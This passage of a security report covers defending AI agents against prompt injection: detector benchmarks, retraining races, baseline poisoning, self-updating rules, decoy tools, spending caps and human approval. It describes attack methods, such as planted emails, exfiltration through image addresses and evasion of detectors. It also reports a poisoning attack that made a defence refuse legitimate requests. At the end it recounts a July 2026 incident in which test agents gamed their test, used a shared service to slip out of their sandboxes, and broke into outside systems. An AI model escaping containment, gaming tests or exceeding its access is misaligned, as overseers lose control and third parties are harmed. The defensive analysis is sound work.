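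### When the agent gets new tools

When the firm connects its assistant to a new accounting package, the traces include tools that are new to the detector. To study this problem, Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on AgentDrift and hid some of the tool names during testing. The table gives the AUROC at the two extremes.

| Detector | All tools familiar | No tools familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Ten features that do not name tools | 0.830 | 0.830 |
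| The same features plus tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 |
| Neural network reading the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 0.674 |
| The same network, trained with some tool names hidden | 0.943 | 0.794 |

Without the special training, the detectors' ranking reverses completely as the tools go from all familiar to all unfamiliar. The order switches when roughly half the tool calls involve unfamiliar tools. A firm that chose its detector by the usual test could end up with the wrong one after a software upgrade.

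The network learns a set of numbers for each tool and keeps one spare set for tools it doesn't know. Nothing in the training data uses the spare set, so its values are arbitrary. In this case, they made honest sessions look like attacks. When every tool was unfamiliar, the network's false positive rate (FPR) rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. Hiding a fifth of the tool names during training let the network learn useful values for the spare set, which kept the FPR at or below 7.0% with no loss of accuracy on familiar tools.

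This repair does not fix every threshold. Abbasi and colleagues rebuilt DriftNet's architecture from its description because the code was not available. Their version reads tool names as text, so an unfamiliar name is not a problem in itself. When they left one kind of work out of the training data and tested on it, the detector still ranked sessions well, with an AUROC of at least 0.904. But it caught only 34.5% of hijackings in banking when the threshold was chosen in advance, and its false positive rate on web tasks rose from 0.1% to 10.6%. A firm would need to check the threshold on its own traffic before relying on the alerts.

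The reversal of rankings may be less severe elsewhere, because AgentDrift's five kinds of work share no tools, which makes the change unusually abrupt. A similar test on recorded AgentDojo sessions did not consistently reproduce the reversal between the two simplest detectors.

### From one benchmark to another

Abbasi and colleagues also trained five detectors on AgentDrift and tested them on recorded AgentDojo sessions, in which real models had used tools under attack. The AUROCs ranged from 0.47 to 0.52, no better than guessing. The rebuilt DriftNet scored 0.481.

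AgentDojo's attacks can be detected, but training on AgentDrift did not help the detectors do it. The same five designs scored between 0.741 and 0.996 when the team trained them on some AgentDojo tasks and tested them on others.

A sixth detector did much better without training on either benchmark. AlignmentCheck, which Meta released in a set of defences for agents, has a language model compare each new tool call with the original request and the earlier calls, and judge whether the new call serves some purpose other than the user's. It doesn't show the model what the tools returned, so planted text cannot reach the model directly. With the open model Llama 3.3 70B, AlignmentCheck had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo.

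Most of AlignmentCheck's alerts would still be false. Under its own alert rule, it flagged 90.0% of hijacked sessions and 17.3% of honest ones. If 2% of sessions were attacked, 1,000 sessions would produce 18 true alerts and about 170 false ones, a precision of 0.096. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 in place of Llama, the false-positive rate fell to 3.8% and precision rose to 0.320. That precision estimate is rough (95% confidence interval 0.203 to 0.591), and on AgentDrift, precision with the same combination was only 0.054. The AgentDojo results may also overstate AlignmentCheck's performance, because Meta had evaluated its instructions on that benchmark.

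Even so, checking whether an action serves the user's request seems the most promising of the four approaches for a firm that has no labelled attacks of its own. The answer depends less on the quirks of a particular data set, and a better model can improve it without new training data.

### How near-perfect and chance-level results can both be true

DriftNet's results on AgentDrift are consistent with the rebuilt version's failure on AgentDojo. Testing within one benchmark measures whether a detector can recognise hijackings in new sessions from the same source as its training sessions, while a transfer test measures whether it has learned something about hijackings in general.

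A detector trained and tested on one benchmark can succeed by learning how the data was made. Abbasi and colleagues tried a model that uses only the words and two-word phrases in a trace, ignoring the order of the steps, and it had an AUROC of 0.999 on AgentDrift. One of its strongest clues was the token "2026", which appears in 74.2% of the benign training traces and 4.6% of the attacked ones. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases appear in 99.6% of the hijacked sessions and in none of the honest ones. Zavrak found a related shortcut on another benchmark. A detector based on tool names and similar details scored 0.898 when the same tasks appeared in the training and test data, but 0.640 on new tasks.

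Pinjari and Saint-Germain argue that DriftNet must be following the sequence of events, because its advantage over the six surface features is greatest for partial and delayed hijacks. But the word-based model did at least as well overall without following any sequence, which weakens this argument. Finding the exact step of the injection would be stronger evidence if that step were harder to guess from position. In AgentDrift, the injection almost always comes at the second step in partial and delayed hijacks, and usually at the third in full ones. DriftNet may well have learned something real about hijacked behaviour, but results on this benchmark cannot distinguish that from use of the shortcuts. To their credit, Pinjari and Saint-Germain measured many of these regularities themselves and make no claim about real traffic.

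Sommer and Paxson described the underlying problem for network security in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). Machine learning is good at finding examples similar to its training data, but an intrusion detector must find new kinds of attack among legitimate activity that varies widely.

A firm monitoring its own assistant falls somewhere between the two tests. The assistant's benign sessions next month will probably resemble this month's, particularly if the work follows a fixed routine, so a model of normal behaviour has a reasonable basis. Outsiders write the attacks, so there is no similar reason to expect new ones to resemble the training data. This favours methods such as TraceAegis over classifiers trained on old attacks, although Abbasi and colleagues did not test TraceAegis, and its own tests covered only a few workflows.

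The study by Abbasi and colleagues may understate how well detectors work. Most of the trained detectors were simple, the only published architecture among them was a reimplementation, and the transfer test ran in one direction between one pair of benchmarks. The 2% attack rate is an assumption, and a firm's true rate could be higher or lower.

Other limits of the study make the detectors look better than they would in practice. All the detectors scored sessions that had already finished, so a correct alert about the office assistant might arrive after the 1,800 dollars was gone. To catch the theft in time, a detector would have to judge each call before it runs, with only part of the trace available. The attacker in the study also never adapts to the detector, although lengthening the planted text was enough to hide nearly all the hijackings from two of the trained detectors.

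## Whether retraining can keep pace with attackers

When an attack gets past a filter, a detector or a trained model, the defender can add it to the training data and train again. The attacker then looks for another way in. Whether retraining can keep pace depends on two average times: A, the time an attacker needs to find a working attack after each update, and D, the time the defender needs to notice the attack, retrain, test the new version and deploy it.

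Suppose that each update closes the only open hole. The agent is then safe for A days on average, exposed for D days, safe again, and so on. Over a long period:

share of time exposed = D / (A + D)

If attackers take an average of 2 days to find a working attack (A) and defenders take an average of 14 days to fix it (D), the agent is exposed for 14 days in every 16, or 87.5% of the time. If A is 30 days and D is 2, it is exposed about 6% of the time. These percentages depend only on the averages, so they hold even if some attacks take an hour to find and others take a month.

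A defender who is far behind gains little from working somewhat faster. In the first case, halving D to 7 days still leaves the agent exposed 78% of the time. To reduce that to 5%, the developer would have to cut D to about two and a half hours.

Making attacks harder to find may be more practical. If each try succeeds independently with probability p and the attacker makes r tries a day, the average time to a successful attack, A, is 1/(p × r) days. With 50 tries a day and a 1% chance of success on each, A is 2 days. Training that cuts p to 0.1% raises A to 20 days, which lowers the exposure from 87.5% to 41%. But an attacker who automates the work to make 500 tries a day brings A back to 2 days.

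### What the simple formula leaves out

Each row after the first changes one assumption.

| Assumption | A = 2, D = 14 | A = 30, D = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each update closes the only hole | 87.5% | 6% |
| Half of all updates fail | 93% | 12% |
| There are ten separate holes | Nearly 100% | 48% |
| The attacker saves up attacks | 100% | 7% |
| Nobody notices for another 30 days | 96% | 52% |
| The developer finds 90% of holes first | 41% | 0.7% |

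If half of all updates fail to close the hole, the developer needs two rounds on average, which doubles D.

An agent with ten holes that open and close independently is exposed whenever at least one is open. If each hole is open for a fraction e of the time, the agent is exposed for a fraction 1 − (1 − e)¹⁰ of the time. Even if the defender closes each hole quickly, the agent is then exposed almost half the time.

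An attacker can also keep searching while one attack still works, and hold the next in reserve. If the attacker finds a new hole every A days, and each hole lasts D days once used, the attacker has a working attack for D/A of the time, or all of the time if A is no more than D. Saving up attacks hardly helps a slow attacker, for whom A is much larger than D.

D includes the time before anyone notices the attack. If the office assistant pays a thief's account, the firm may not find out until the real supplier asks for the money a month later. That month raises the exposure in the second case from 6% to 52%, although the repair still takes two days.

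The last row is the most encouraging. If developers attack their own system and close 90% of the holes first, an attacker has to find ten holes on average to get one that still works, so A is ten times as long.

The damage also depends on more than how long agents stay exposed. An attacker who sends a working injection to a thousand inboxes may do most of the harm on the first day, before any retraining could help.

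### Adding the cost of each move

FlipIt, a game that van Dijk, Juels and colleagues introduced in 2013, adds a penalty for each move to the race between attacker and defender. The two compete for one resource, such as a computer or a password. Either can take control at any moment by making a move, but neither can see who has control until they move. A player's score is the share of time they are in control, minus the penalties for their moves.

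Suppose that control of an agent is worth 100 dollars a day to an attacker, and each takeover costs 1,000 dollars. The defender retakes control every T days, at moments the attacker cannot predict. A takeover then lasts T/2 days on average and brings in 50 × T dollars, so a profit-seeking attacker has a reason to attack only if T is more than 20. If the attacker can see when the defender retakes control, for example because the developer announces new versions, the attacker can strike immediately afterwards and keep control for all T days. The defender then has to retake control at least every 10 days to make attacks unprofitable.

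FlipIt suits password changes better than retraining, because a defensive move in the game always restores control, and retraining may not. Each takeover in the game is also a separate expense, but an attacker who reuses a 1,000-dollar injection against a thousand similar firms pays 1 dollar per firm. At that price, the defender would have to move about every half hour.

### How laboratories attack and retrain

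Several developers now attack their own agents and retrain them against the attacks they find. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this process for Atlas, a browser with an agent that clicks and types on web pages. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write prompt injections. This model sends a draft attack to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The model uses these to revise the draft, and repeats the cycle several times before settling on an attack.

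In one attack the model found, a planted email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive, when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained the browser agent against the strongest attacks, concentrating on those that still worked, and released the new version to all Atlas users. It also uses the records of successful attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards.

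The internal attacker has an advantage because it has access to reasoning that OpenAI hides from outsiders. This could let OpenAI discover a high share of attacks first, as in the last row of the table. But OpenAI does not state that share, how long a cycle takes or how much attack success falls.

Google DeepMind also fine-tunes Gemini as part of a continuous loop, according to SecurityWeek. *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google handles attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs. Google collects new attacks from its own testers, automated tools, public disclosures and outside researchers it pays for reports. It then generates variants of each attack for training and testing.

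Gavish also says that staff can change a setting, such as which tools may follow one another, or block a text pattern faster than they can retrain a model. Google therefore has at least two values of D. Blocking a pattern may take very little time, but an attacker can probably reword the text just as quickly, so A is also short. Retraining on many variants takes longer but should leave the attacker with more work. Gavish does not say how long either kind of repair takes.

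There is some evidence that training can protect against attacks it did not include. He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, trained models against a simulated attacker that was rewarded for varying its attacks. The models learned to judge whether an embedded instruction was relevant to the user's task, instead of looking for known attack patterns. Six kinds of adaptive attack each succeeded less than 10% of the time, with averages of 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models tested. These rates are far below those that adaptive attackers achieved against many earlier defences, so A has probably risen, but a persistent attacker could still find an attack that works.

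### How fast attackers work

Automated attacks that refine a text by trial and error can need hundreds of runs of the agent for each task, according to *PIPETTE* (2026). How long this takes depends on the attacker's access. If an attack needs 300 runs of two minutes each, it takes ten hours on the attacker's own copy of the agent, or half an hour on 20 copies running at once. An attacker who has no copy and can only send the real office assistant three emails a day would need 100 days.

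Official reports on AI and cyberattacks mostly cover attackers who use AI agents to break into ordinary computer systems, rather than attacks on the agents themselves, but they give some idea of how fast attackers are becoming. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attacks are faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploit familiar weaknesses. An earlier NCSC assessment, which DIGIT summarised, found that the time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its exploitation had already shrunk to days, so firms that are slow to install updates lose the benefit of a developer's quick repair.

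AI also helps defenders. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month, and that at the start of November officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, expect attackers to benefit more from AI unless defenders build attacking agents of their own. An attacker who can try thousands of targets at almost no cost can profit from a few successes. This argument is economic and includes no measured times.

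None of these sources measures A or D for prompt injection. OpenAI and Google presumably know how long their own updates take, but A is hard for anyone to observe because attackers do not disclose when they start work. The published evidence is therefore compatible with both 87.5% and 6%. Retraining probably keeps pace with people who reuse known injections, since one update can cover many variants, but there is much less reason to think it keeps pace with someone who can practise on a copy of the agent.

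### Stale and poisoned baselines

An anomaly baseline goes out of date even without an attack, because legitimate sessions can look suspicious once the agent has new tools. Frequent updates fix this, but they also let an attacker who can influence recent sessions influence what counts as normal.

Researchers met both difficulties in ordinary computer security. In 1996, Forrest and colleagues showed that short sequences of system calls, the requests a program makes to its operating system, could serve as a profile of normal behaviour. In 2002, Wagner and Soto showed that an attacker could imitate such a profile by padding an attack with harmless calls. Later work on network monitoring, including a 2009 study by Rubinstein and colleagues, examined gradual poisoning, in which an attacker adds a little unusual traffic at a time and a detector that retrains on it slowly comes to accept it.

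The same could happen to the office assistant. Suppose its baseline accepts any payment up to 5% above the largest one so far, and updates itself every night. A dishonest supplier whose largest invoice was 1,800 dollars could raise each new invoice by 5%. After 21 updates, a payment of 5,000 dollars would look normal, and none of the invoices would have raised an alert.

Many designs avoid the problem by assuming that there are no attacks at the start. *ProvAgent* (2026), a detector for computer networks, builds its profiles during a short period assumed to be free of attacks. That assumption may be reasonable for the first baseline, which developers can build from test sessions, but it does not help with later updates. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes manipulated feedback and tampering with monitoring data among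 the threats to AI applications already in use.

A firm can also have people approve every change to the baseline. In *Enforcing Benign Trajectories*, Dang (2026) used a system called Praetor to measure how burdensome this might be. Praetor learns from honest sessions which tools may follow each sequence of three calls, and what range of values each call normally contains. It checks each call before it runs and blocks any that does not fit.

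Praetor initially caused 2.0% of honest tasks to fail. Dang then replaced a fifth of the agent's tools to simulate a change in its work, and the failure rate rose to 24.0%. One update with 350 human-approved sequences reduced it to 3.8%. Dang estimates the labour at 8.75 hours, or 90 seconds per sequence, which may be affordable for a large company that changes its tools once a year. The update also relies on reviewers to recognise a malicious sequence in that time, and a payment to a thief's account can look ordinary. Dang says the system's guarantees do not cover deliberate poisoning of the original training sessions.

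### Praetor against adaptive attackers

In three structured workflows, such as customer service, attacks succeeded 79.0% of the time with no defence and 2.2% with Praetor. The rate with Praetor was higher for less predictable work, at 8.6% for a travel planner and 12.6% for a research agent.

Dang also tested attackers who knew something about the baseline. Those who had 90% of the training sessions succeeded 0.8% of the time. In another test, the attacker had 100 tries per target and saw only whether Praetor allowed or blocked each call. The attacker discovered 88% of the permitted next steps, including every high-value tool, but succeeded against only 1.2% of targets. The order of the tools was therefore easy to learn, but the limits on the values in each call stopped most of the attacks.

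Altered text can get past those limits because Praetor converts text values into numbers that represent their meaning and accepts a new value if it is close enough to earlier ones. When Dang replaced words with synonyms, 18% of 500 altered texts got through. Requiring an exact match with earlier values for sensitive fields, such as file paths, reduced this to 0.4%, provided that someone had listed every sensitive field. For the office assistant, an exact match on bank accounts amounts to using the supplier register again, so the strongest part of the learned baseline is a fixed list that somebody has to maintain.

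A budget of 100 tries is also small, since automated attacks can need hundreds. If each further 100 tries had the same independent 1.2% chance of success, an attacker with 1,000 tries would succeed against about 11% of targets.

### Policies that update themselves

Some recent defences write a new rule after each attack instead of retraining a model. SED (Self-Evolving Defense) checks whether a finished session was harmful. If it was, a language model writes a rule, which the system stores and retrieves for similar tasks later. In *AgentAntibody*, Weng, Feng and colleagues (2026) propose a similar library of defences that grows with each encounter. Once such a system has recognised an attack, D could be very short.

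The attacker can try to corrupt the rules, however. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, made five direct attempts on SED, and all of them failed:

- They tried to get the attacker's own text into a stored rule, but the model wrote a defensive rule instead of copying it.
- They added other memories to crowd out a useful rule, but SED retrieves rules by relevance and still found it.
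- They supplied related rules in the hope that SED would merge them into an unsafe one. It kept or strengthened the protection.
- They planted forged records of harmful actions. The judging step was not fooled in any of ten cases.
- They split a harmful act into innocent-looking steps, and SED recognised the combined harm in all three cases.

These results are encouraging but rest on few trials. Zero successes in ten trials is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%.

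A genuine attack did more damage. Noor and Jiang planted an instruction that made an agent on Slack add an outsider to a private channel. SED correctly judged the session harmful, but the rule it wrote could cover adding anyone, not just people whom untrusted text had asked the agent to add. Before the attack, the agent completed all 50 legitimate requests to add or invite people. Afterwards it completed 18 (36%), and it wrongly refused at least one request in each of the ten test runs. In a second batch of runs, it completed 52% of requests.

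The agent still did unrelated work perfectly, and the original injection failed in all 60 attempts. The attacker had made the defence too strict without weakening it. Later honest use brought the completion rate back to about 60–65%, but the overly strict rule stayed in memory. Similarly, the office assistant might lose one payment to a thief through a changed bank account, then adopt a rule against paying any supplier that has changed banks. A rival or a vandal might want this disruption, and a thief might benefit if the frustrated owner turned the defence off.

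The attack works only if the agent obeys the first injection, because SED otherwise has no harmful session to learn from. Two open models, Nemotron and gpt-oss-120b, were vulnerable, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 resisted the injections in these tests. SED can also produce needlessly strict rules without an attacker, because its judging step sometimes classed legitimate actions, such as adding a colleague to a channel, as harmful.

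Noor and Jiang tried two fixes. The first gives the model that writes the rule a legitimate example to compare with the attack. The second tests each new rule on automatically generated legitimate requests and narrows the rule if it would block them.

| Legitimate requests completed | Nemotron | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| After the attack | 52% | 44% |
| With a legitimate example | 82% | 72% |
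| With a test for overly broad rules | 88% | 60% |

Both repairs kept the protection against the original injection. Some wrongful refusals remained even when the rule was correct, because the agent applied it too cautiously. The study covers one defence and mainly one kind of action, so other self-updating systems may behave differently.

### Decoys that need no baseline

Decoy tools avoid the choice between stale and poisoned baselines because they do not depend on a record of normal behaviour. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) gave agents three fake tools that no honest task requires, with names such as "export all user data". Calling one raises an alarm and does nothing else. AgentShield also plants fake passwords and similar secrets, and checks values such as bank accounts and email domains against a list of approved ones. It raised no false alarms in 485 honest sessions with GPT-4o-mini,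 which is especially useful when real attacks are rare.

For the adaptive test, Rassul and Rashid wrote 48 attacks, simulating attackers who knew different amounts about the defence, in some cases every detail. They planned to run each attack three times in each of three languages on four models, for a total of 1,728 runs, and their results table covers 1,722 of these.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Detected | Missed |
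|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 | 43 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17 | 12 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24 | 22 | 2 |

The seven misses had simple causes. Llama sometimes put spaces in a bank account number, so the exact comparison failed, and DeepSeek put stolen credentials in a field that AgentShield did not check. Developers can fix both faults in the code without retraining anything.

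The evidence is weaker than the total of 1,728 suggests, because AgentShield could only miss attacks that succeeded, and only 84 did. The attacks were also adaptive only in a limited sense. *PIPETTE* distinguishes attackers who know the defence from attackers who refine their texts through repeated tries, and Rassul and Rashid tested only the first kind. Some of their attacks told the agent to call a decoy, which an attacker would avoid if they recognised it.

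In the standard tests, the list of approved values raised more alarms (458) than the decoy tools (82). The list is an ordinary access rule, like the supplier register. An attacker who makes the agent send a document to an approved contact with an approved tool sets off no alarm from either.

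## Limiting the damage a compromised agent can do

Filters, trained refusals, anomaly detectors and decoys all let some attacks through, and even correct access rules permit some harmful actions. Suppose an attack has worked and the office assistant is now pursuing a thief's goal. The firm's loss depends on what the assistant can reach, how fast it can act and how soon someone stops it. The firm can limit all three in advance, without knowing which attack will succeed.

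### Blast radius, likelihood and loss

An agent's blast radius is everything a hijacker could read, change or trigger through it. For the office assistant, this includes supplier payments, the company drive, the assistant's own notes and whatever a colleague's agent does after reading a file the assistant has shared. The blast radius depends on the agent's permissions and connections, so it is the same whether or not an attack is under way.

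The realised loss is usually smaller. A thief may want only one payment, or someone may notice the attack early. The likelihood of compromise is a separate matter again, and it enters the calculation as a probability:

expected loss = P(compromise) × average loss after a compromise ≤ P(compromise) × largest loss within the blast radius

Training a model to resist injections lowers the probability that one will fool it. Moving the contracts folder out of the assistant's reach doesn't make the planted invoice any less likely to fool the model, but it prevents the attack from leaking the contracts.

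*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) separated these effects in a simulation with 13 tasks and 12 tools. A strict monitor limited each tool call to what the task required. Adding model-based filters to this monitor cut the success rate of a single disguised injection from 4% to 0.3%. The filters made no difference in the worst case, a fully compromised model that always obeys the attacker and tries every attack in a library. The attacker then succeeded in 23.1% of sessions with or without them.

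The permissions greatly reduced the harm. A simpler monitor, which restricted only the choice of tools, had an average harm score of 7.08 out of 10 against the same attacker. The strict monitor's score was 0.69, because the remaining attacks were mild, such as putting false statements in a report the agent was supposed to write.

### The most a thief can take before shutdown

For harm that accumulates at a known rate, such as theft by repeated payments, there is a simple upper limit:

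loss before shutdown ≤ min(hard cap, rate of harm × (detection time + response time))

Suppose the firm lowers the assistant's payment limit to 200 dollars and allows four payments an hour. A hijacked assistant can then send a thief 800 dollars an hour. If an alert reaches staff after two hours and staff take another half hour to cut off its access, the thief can take 2,000 dollars. If the bank also caps the assistant's payments at 1,000 dollars a day, the thief can take only 1,000.

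The cap decides the result here. The thief reaches it after an hour and a quarter, before staff even get the alert, so a faster response would save nothing unless detection also became much faster. Other assumptions give different results:

| Change to the example | Largest loss without the cap | Largest loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| The alert arrives after 15 minutes | $600 | $600 |
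| The payment limit is still 5,000 dollars | $50,000 | $1,000 |
| Shutdown comes after 30 days | $576,000 | $30,000 |

The last row assumes that the assistant runs 24 hours a day and the account has enough money. A daily cap resets every day, so the firm also needs a monthly cap.

A cap is also weaker if the software resets the daily total to zero at midnight. A thief who starts at 22:45 can then make five payments before midnight and five after, taking the full 2,000 dollars in two and a half hours. Checking each payment against the total for the previous 24 hours prevents this.

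### Why leaked data has no such limit

The assistant can share the contracts folder with a single tool call, so the leak may be complete before any alert. Much of the harm comes later, when a competitor uses the prices or a thief uses a password, and shutting down the assistant won't prevent that.

Limiting the volume of outgoing data doesn't limit the harm. With a limit of one megabyte an hour, a thief could take 2.5 megabytes in two and a half hours, which is roughly a thousand pages of plain text. A password may take up only 20 bytes, and it can give the thief access to systems that the assistant could never reach.

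The firm therefore has to limit leaks in advance. It can keep the data out of the assistant's reach, or prevent an assistant that has read the data from sending anything outside. Changing passwords regularly also makes stolen ones useless sooner, but the firm can't change the contents of a signed contract.

### Sandboxes, network limits and credentials

A sandbox is an isolated environment, often a simulated computer, that restricts which files, programs and connections the code inside it can use. The firm could have the assistant open each attachment in a sandbox that contains only that attachment, so a malicious file could not reach the company drive. A sandbox does not protect anything the agent can affect through its permitted tools, so a compromised assistant that can pay invoices from inside the sandbox can still send money to a thief.

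Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, recommend placing limits inside one another. A sandbox for the program sits within restrictions on files, then the network, then the rate of requests, and finally the total budget. An agent that gets past one limit still faces the next, unless the same flaw breaks both.

Outbound network limits let the agent connect only to approved addresses, but stolen data can still leave by any approved route that can carry it, such as the assistant's own email. The limits can also miss connections that people don't think of as sending data. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which planted text made the app load an invisible image. The image's web address contained the user's conversation, so requesting the image sent the conversation to the attacker. The instructions stayed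 in the app's memory, so later conversations leaked too. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers now stop agents from automatically opening web addresses that are not already publicly indexed. An address containing a private conversation would not normally be indexed.

Credentials are the passwords and digital keys that prove a program may use a service. A narrow credential might open only the invoices folder, and a short-lived one might expire after an hour. The Cloud Security Alliance credits such credentials, together with strict limits on outbound traffic, with keeping one compromised component from becoming a full breach. But a hijacked agent can do a lot of damage in an hour, and it may be able to request a new credential when the old one expires.

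A credential's expiry matters most when an attacker has copied it and no longer needs the agent. If the copy works for 30 days, the theft can continue for up to 30 days after staff shut down the agent, unless they also revoke the credential. The response time in the formula therefore has to include the time needed to revoke every credential the agent held.

### Caps, delays and shutdown

Rate limits and spending caps work only if the model cannot change them, so the bank or the payment software should enforce them. They should also apply to the whole account. If ten copies of the assistant each have a cap of 1,000 dollars, an attacker whose injection works on every copy can steal 10,000 dollars. Even with an account-wide cap, an attacker can steal any amount up to the limit, and one who only wants to cause trouble can use up the day's allowance so that genuine suppliers go unpaid.

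The firm could also stage the assistant's actions, which means having it prepare an action that takes effect only later. For example, payments could wait in a queue and emails could wait as drafts. If every payment waits for h hours and staff can cancel the queue, the largest loss without a cap becomes:

rate of harm × max(0, detection time + response time − h)

With a two-hour wait, the loss in the example falls from 2,000 to 400 dollars. With a three-hour wait it falls to nothing. The delay helps only if someone discovers the attack in time, since a queue that nobody checks just pays the thief later. It also does nothing about reading, and urgent payments need an exception that an attacker may try to use. (For actions that have already taken effect, the firm has to rely on reversing them.)

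Shutdown stops the agent altogether. Its main weakness is that a person or an automated system has to trigger it. It may also fail to stop work the agent has already started, such as a scheduled payment or a program on another computer. To shut down the office assistant properly, staff would have to stop the model, revoke its credentials and cancel its pending actions.

### Asking a person to approve

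Human approval can stop harm that no fixed rule describes, such as a suspicious-looking payment to a new supplier. To limit approval requests, Huang and Zhou propose a gate that always refuses some actions, always allows some low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. The gate sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them.

A hijacked agent can exploit human approval by asking repeatedly. If a reviewer misses 10% of malicious requests and judges each one independently, an agent that makes 25 such requests has a 93% chance of getting at least one approved.

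Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a reviewer who also becomes less careful. The probability of catching a malicious request is:

h = 0.9 × max(0.3, 1 − 0.3L) × 0.93ᵏ

L, the average number of approval requests per ordinary task, represents fatigue, and k is the number of earlier requests or attacks. With 0.6 requests per task, the reviewer catches the first malicious request 74% of the time and the fifth 55% of the time. The chance that at least one of five malicious requests gets through is 89%, compared with 41% for a reviewer whose catch rate stays at 90%.

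In one set-up, the model was fully compromised and the reviewer was the only protection. The attacker caused a severe action in every session. Even when the reviewer never tired and repetition had no effect, the attacker succeeded in 92.6% of sessions. Aljumaily and colleagues then limited each session to a fixed number of approval requests, after which the software refused everything else that needed approval.

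| Approval requests allowed per session | Sessions with a severe action | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.3% | 95.4% |
| 2 | 37.4% | 99.4% |
| 4 | 73.2% | 99.5% |
| 8 | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| No limit | 100% | 99.5% |

The budget restores a limit, but even a budget of one leaves a risk that few firms would accept for severe actions. The strict monitor allowed no severe actions. Also asking a person to confirm the most severe actions achieved nothing, because the monitor had already blocked the malicious ones. But when the software also asked the person to confirm milder actions that the rules permitted, after the agent had read outside text, the attacker's success rate fell from 23.1% to 8.7%.

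This required 0.57 approval requests per ordinary task. At that rate, an assistant that runs 50 sessions a day would interrupt someone about 28 times, enough to risk careless approval. There are fewer interruptions if the software requests approval only for actions that follow outside text, but then the protection depends on tracking that text correctly. With a weaker monitor, this change raised the share of sessions with severe actions from 1.7% to 7.7% when the tracking failed completely.

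The study simulates its reviewer with an equation, so the percentages do not predict how real people behave. The team's measurements of a small real model also contradicted another of the simulation's assumptions, about how obedience rises with the strength of an attack. But the case for a fixed budget requires only that people sometimes make mistakes and that the agent can keep asking.

One person may also be supervising several agents at once. The Frontier Model Forum says reviewing every output becomes impractical when agents work in parallel, and warns that approvals users click through can create an "illusion of oversight".

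### Designing as if the agent will be compromised

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that security should not depend on the model's good behaviour. For a firm deciding how to set up its assistant, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The agent reads text that outsiders can write, and has permissions that they would like to use.
2. Nobody can show that the model will never obey such text.
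3. The agent runs often enough for a small risk to matter.
4. Software outside the model can limit the damage, whatever the model tries to do.
5. The limits cost less than the losses they prevent.

If all five are true, the firm should arrange things so that it could survive a successful attack.

The office assistant clearly meets the first condition. An agent that reads only the firm's own records may not. The firm can sometimes avoid the condition by splitting a job between one agent that reads outside mail and another that handles private files, with neither able to do both.

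If an agent receives ten malicious emails each week and each has an independent 0.1% chance of compromising it, the chance of at least one compromise in a year is about 41%.

One objection to the second condition is that better models will soon make the other protections unnecessary. Models have become harder to hijack, and the instructions and software around them also help. After its models attacked outside systems during a test in July 2026, OpenAI repeated that kind of test with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software. The models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

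*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that such measures reduce attacks but gives two reasons not to rely on them alone. Ordinary language is ambiguous, so even a careful model may misjudge what the user has authorised. A model's behaviour can also vary between runs or change when an attacker alters the input. Ambiguity is only a partial reason, because whoever writes a formal policy has to resolve it too. The firm's harder problem is verification, because a test in which every attack fails does not show that the model is immune.

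People may also give a more reliable model more permissions. If the firm halves the likelihood of compromise and then raises the payment cap tenfold, its largest expected loss is five times as high. Better models are a good reason to relax some limits, but the limits still matter.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The fourth condition faces a more serious challenge, which is that a capable model might find flaws in the software meant to contain it and break out. The incident at OpenAI is the best-documented evidence for this view.

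In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model responsible for most of what followed. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Some agents tried to pass the test by looking for the answers elsewhere, with no outside attacker involved. They had a strong reason to do so, because no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198.

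The agents worked in sandboxes and were not supposed to have internet access or contact with one another. But the sandboxes shared an internal service that supplied software packages, and agents used it to exchange messages and reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

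*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* identifies three principles that failed:

- **Complete mediation.** The shared service's own requests bypassed the controls on direct connections.
- **Secure information flow.** The service gave supposedly isolated agents a place to communicate.
- **Least privilege.** Access intended for fetching packages let the agents make arbitrary internet requests.

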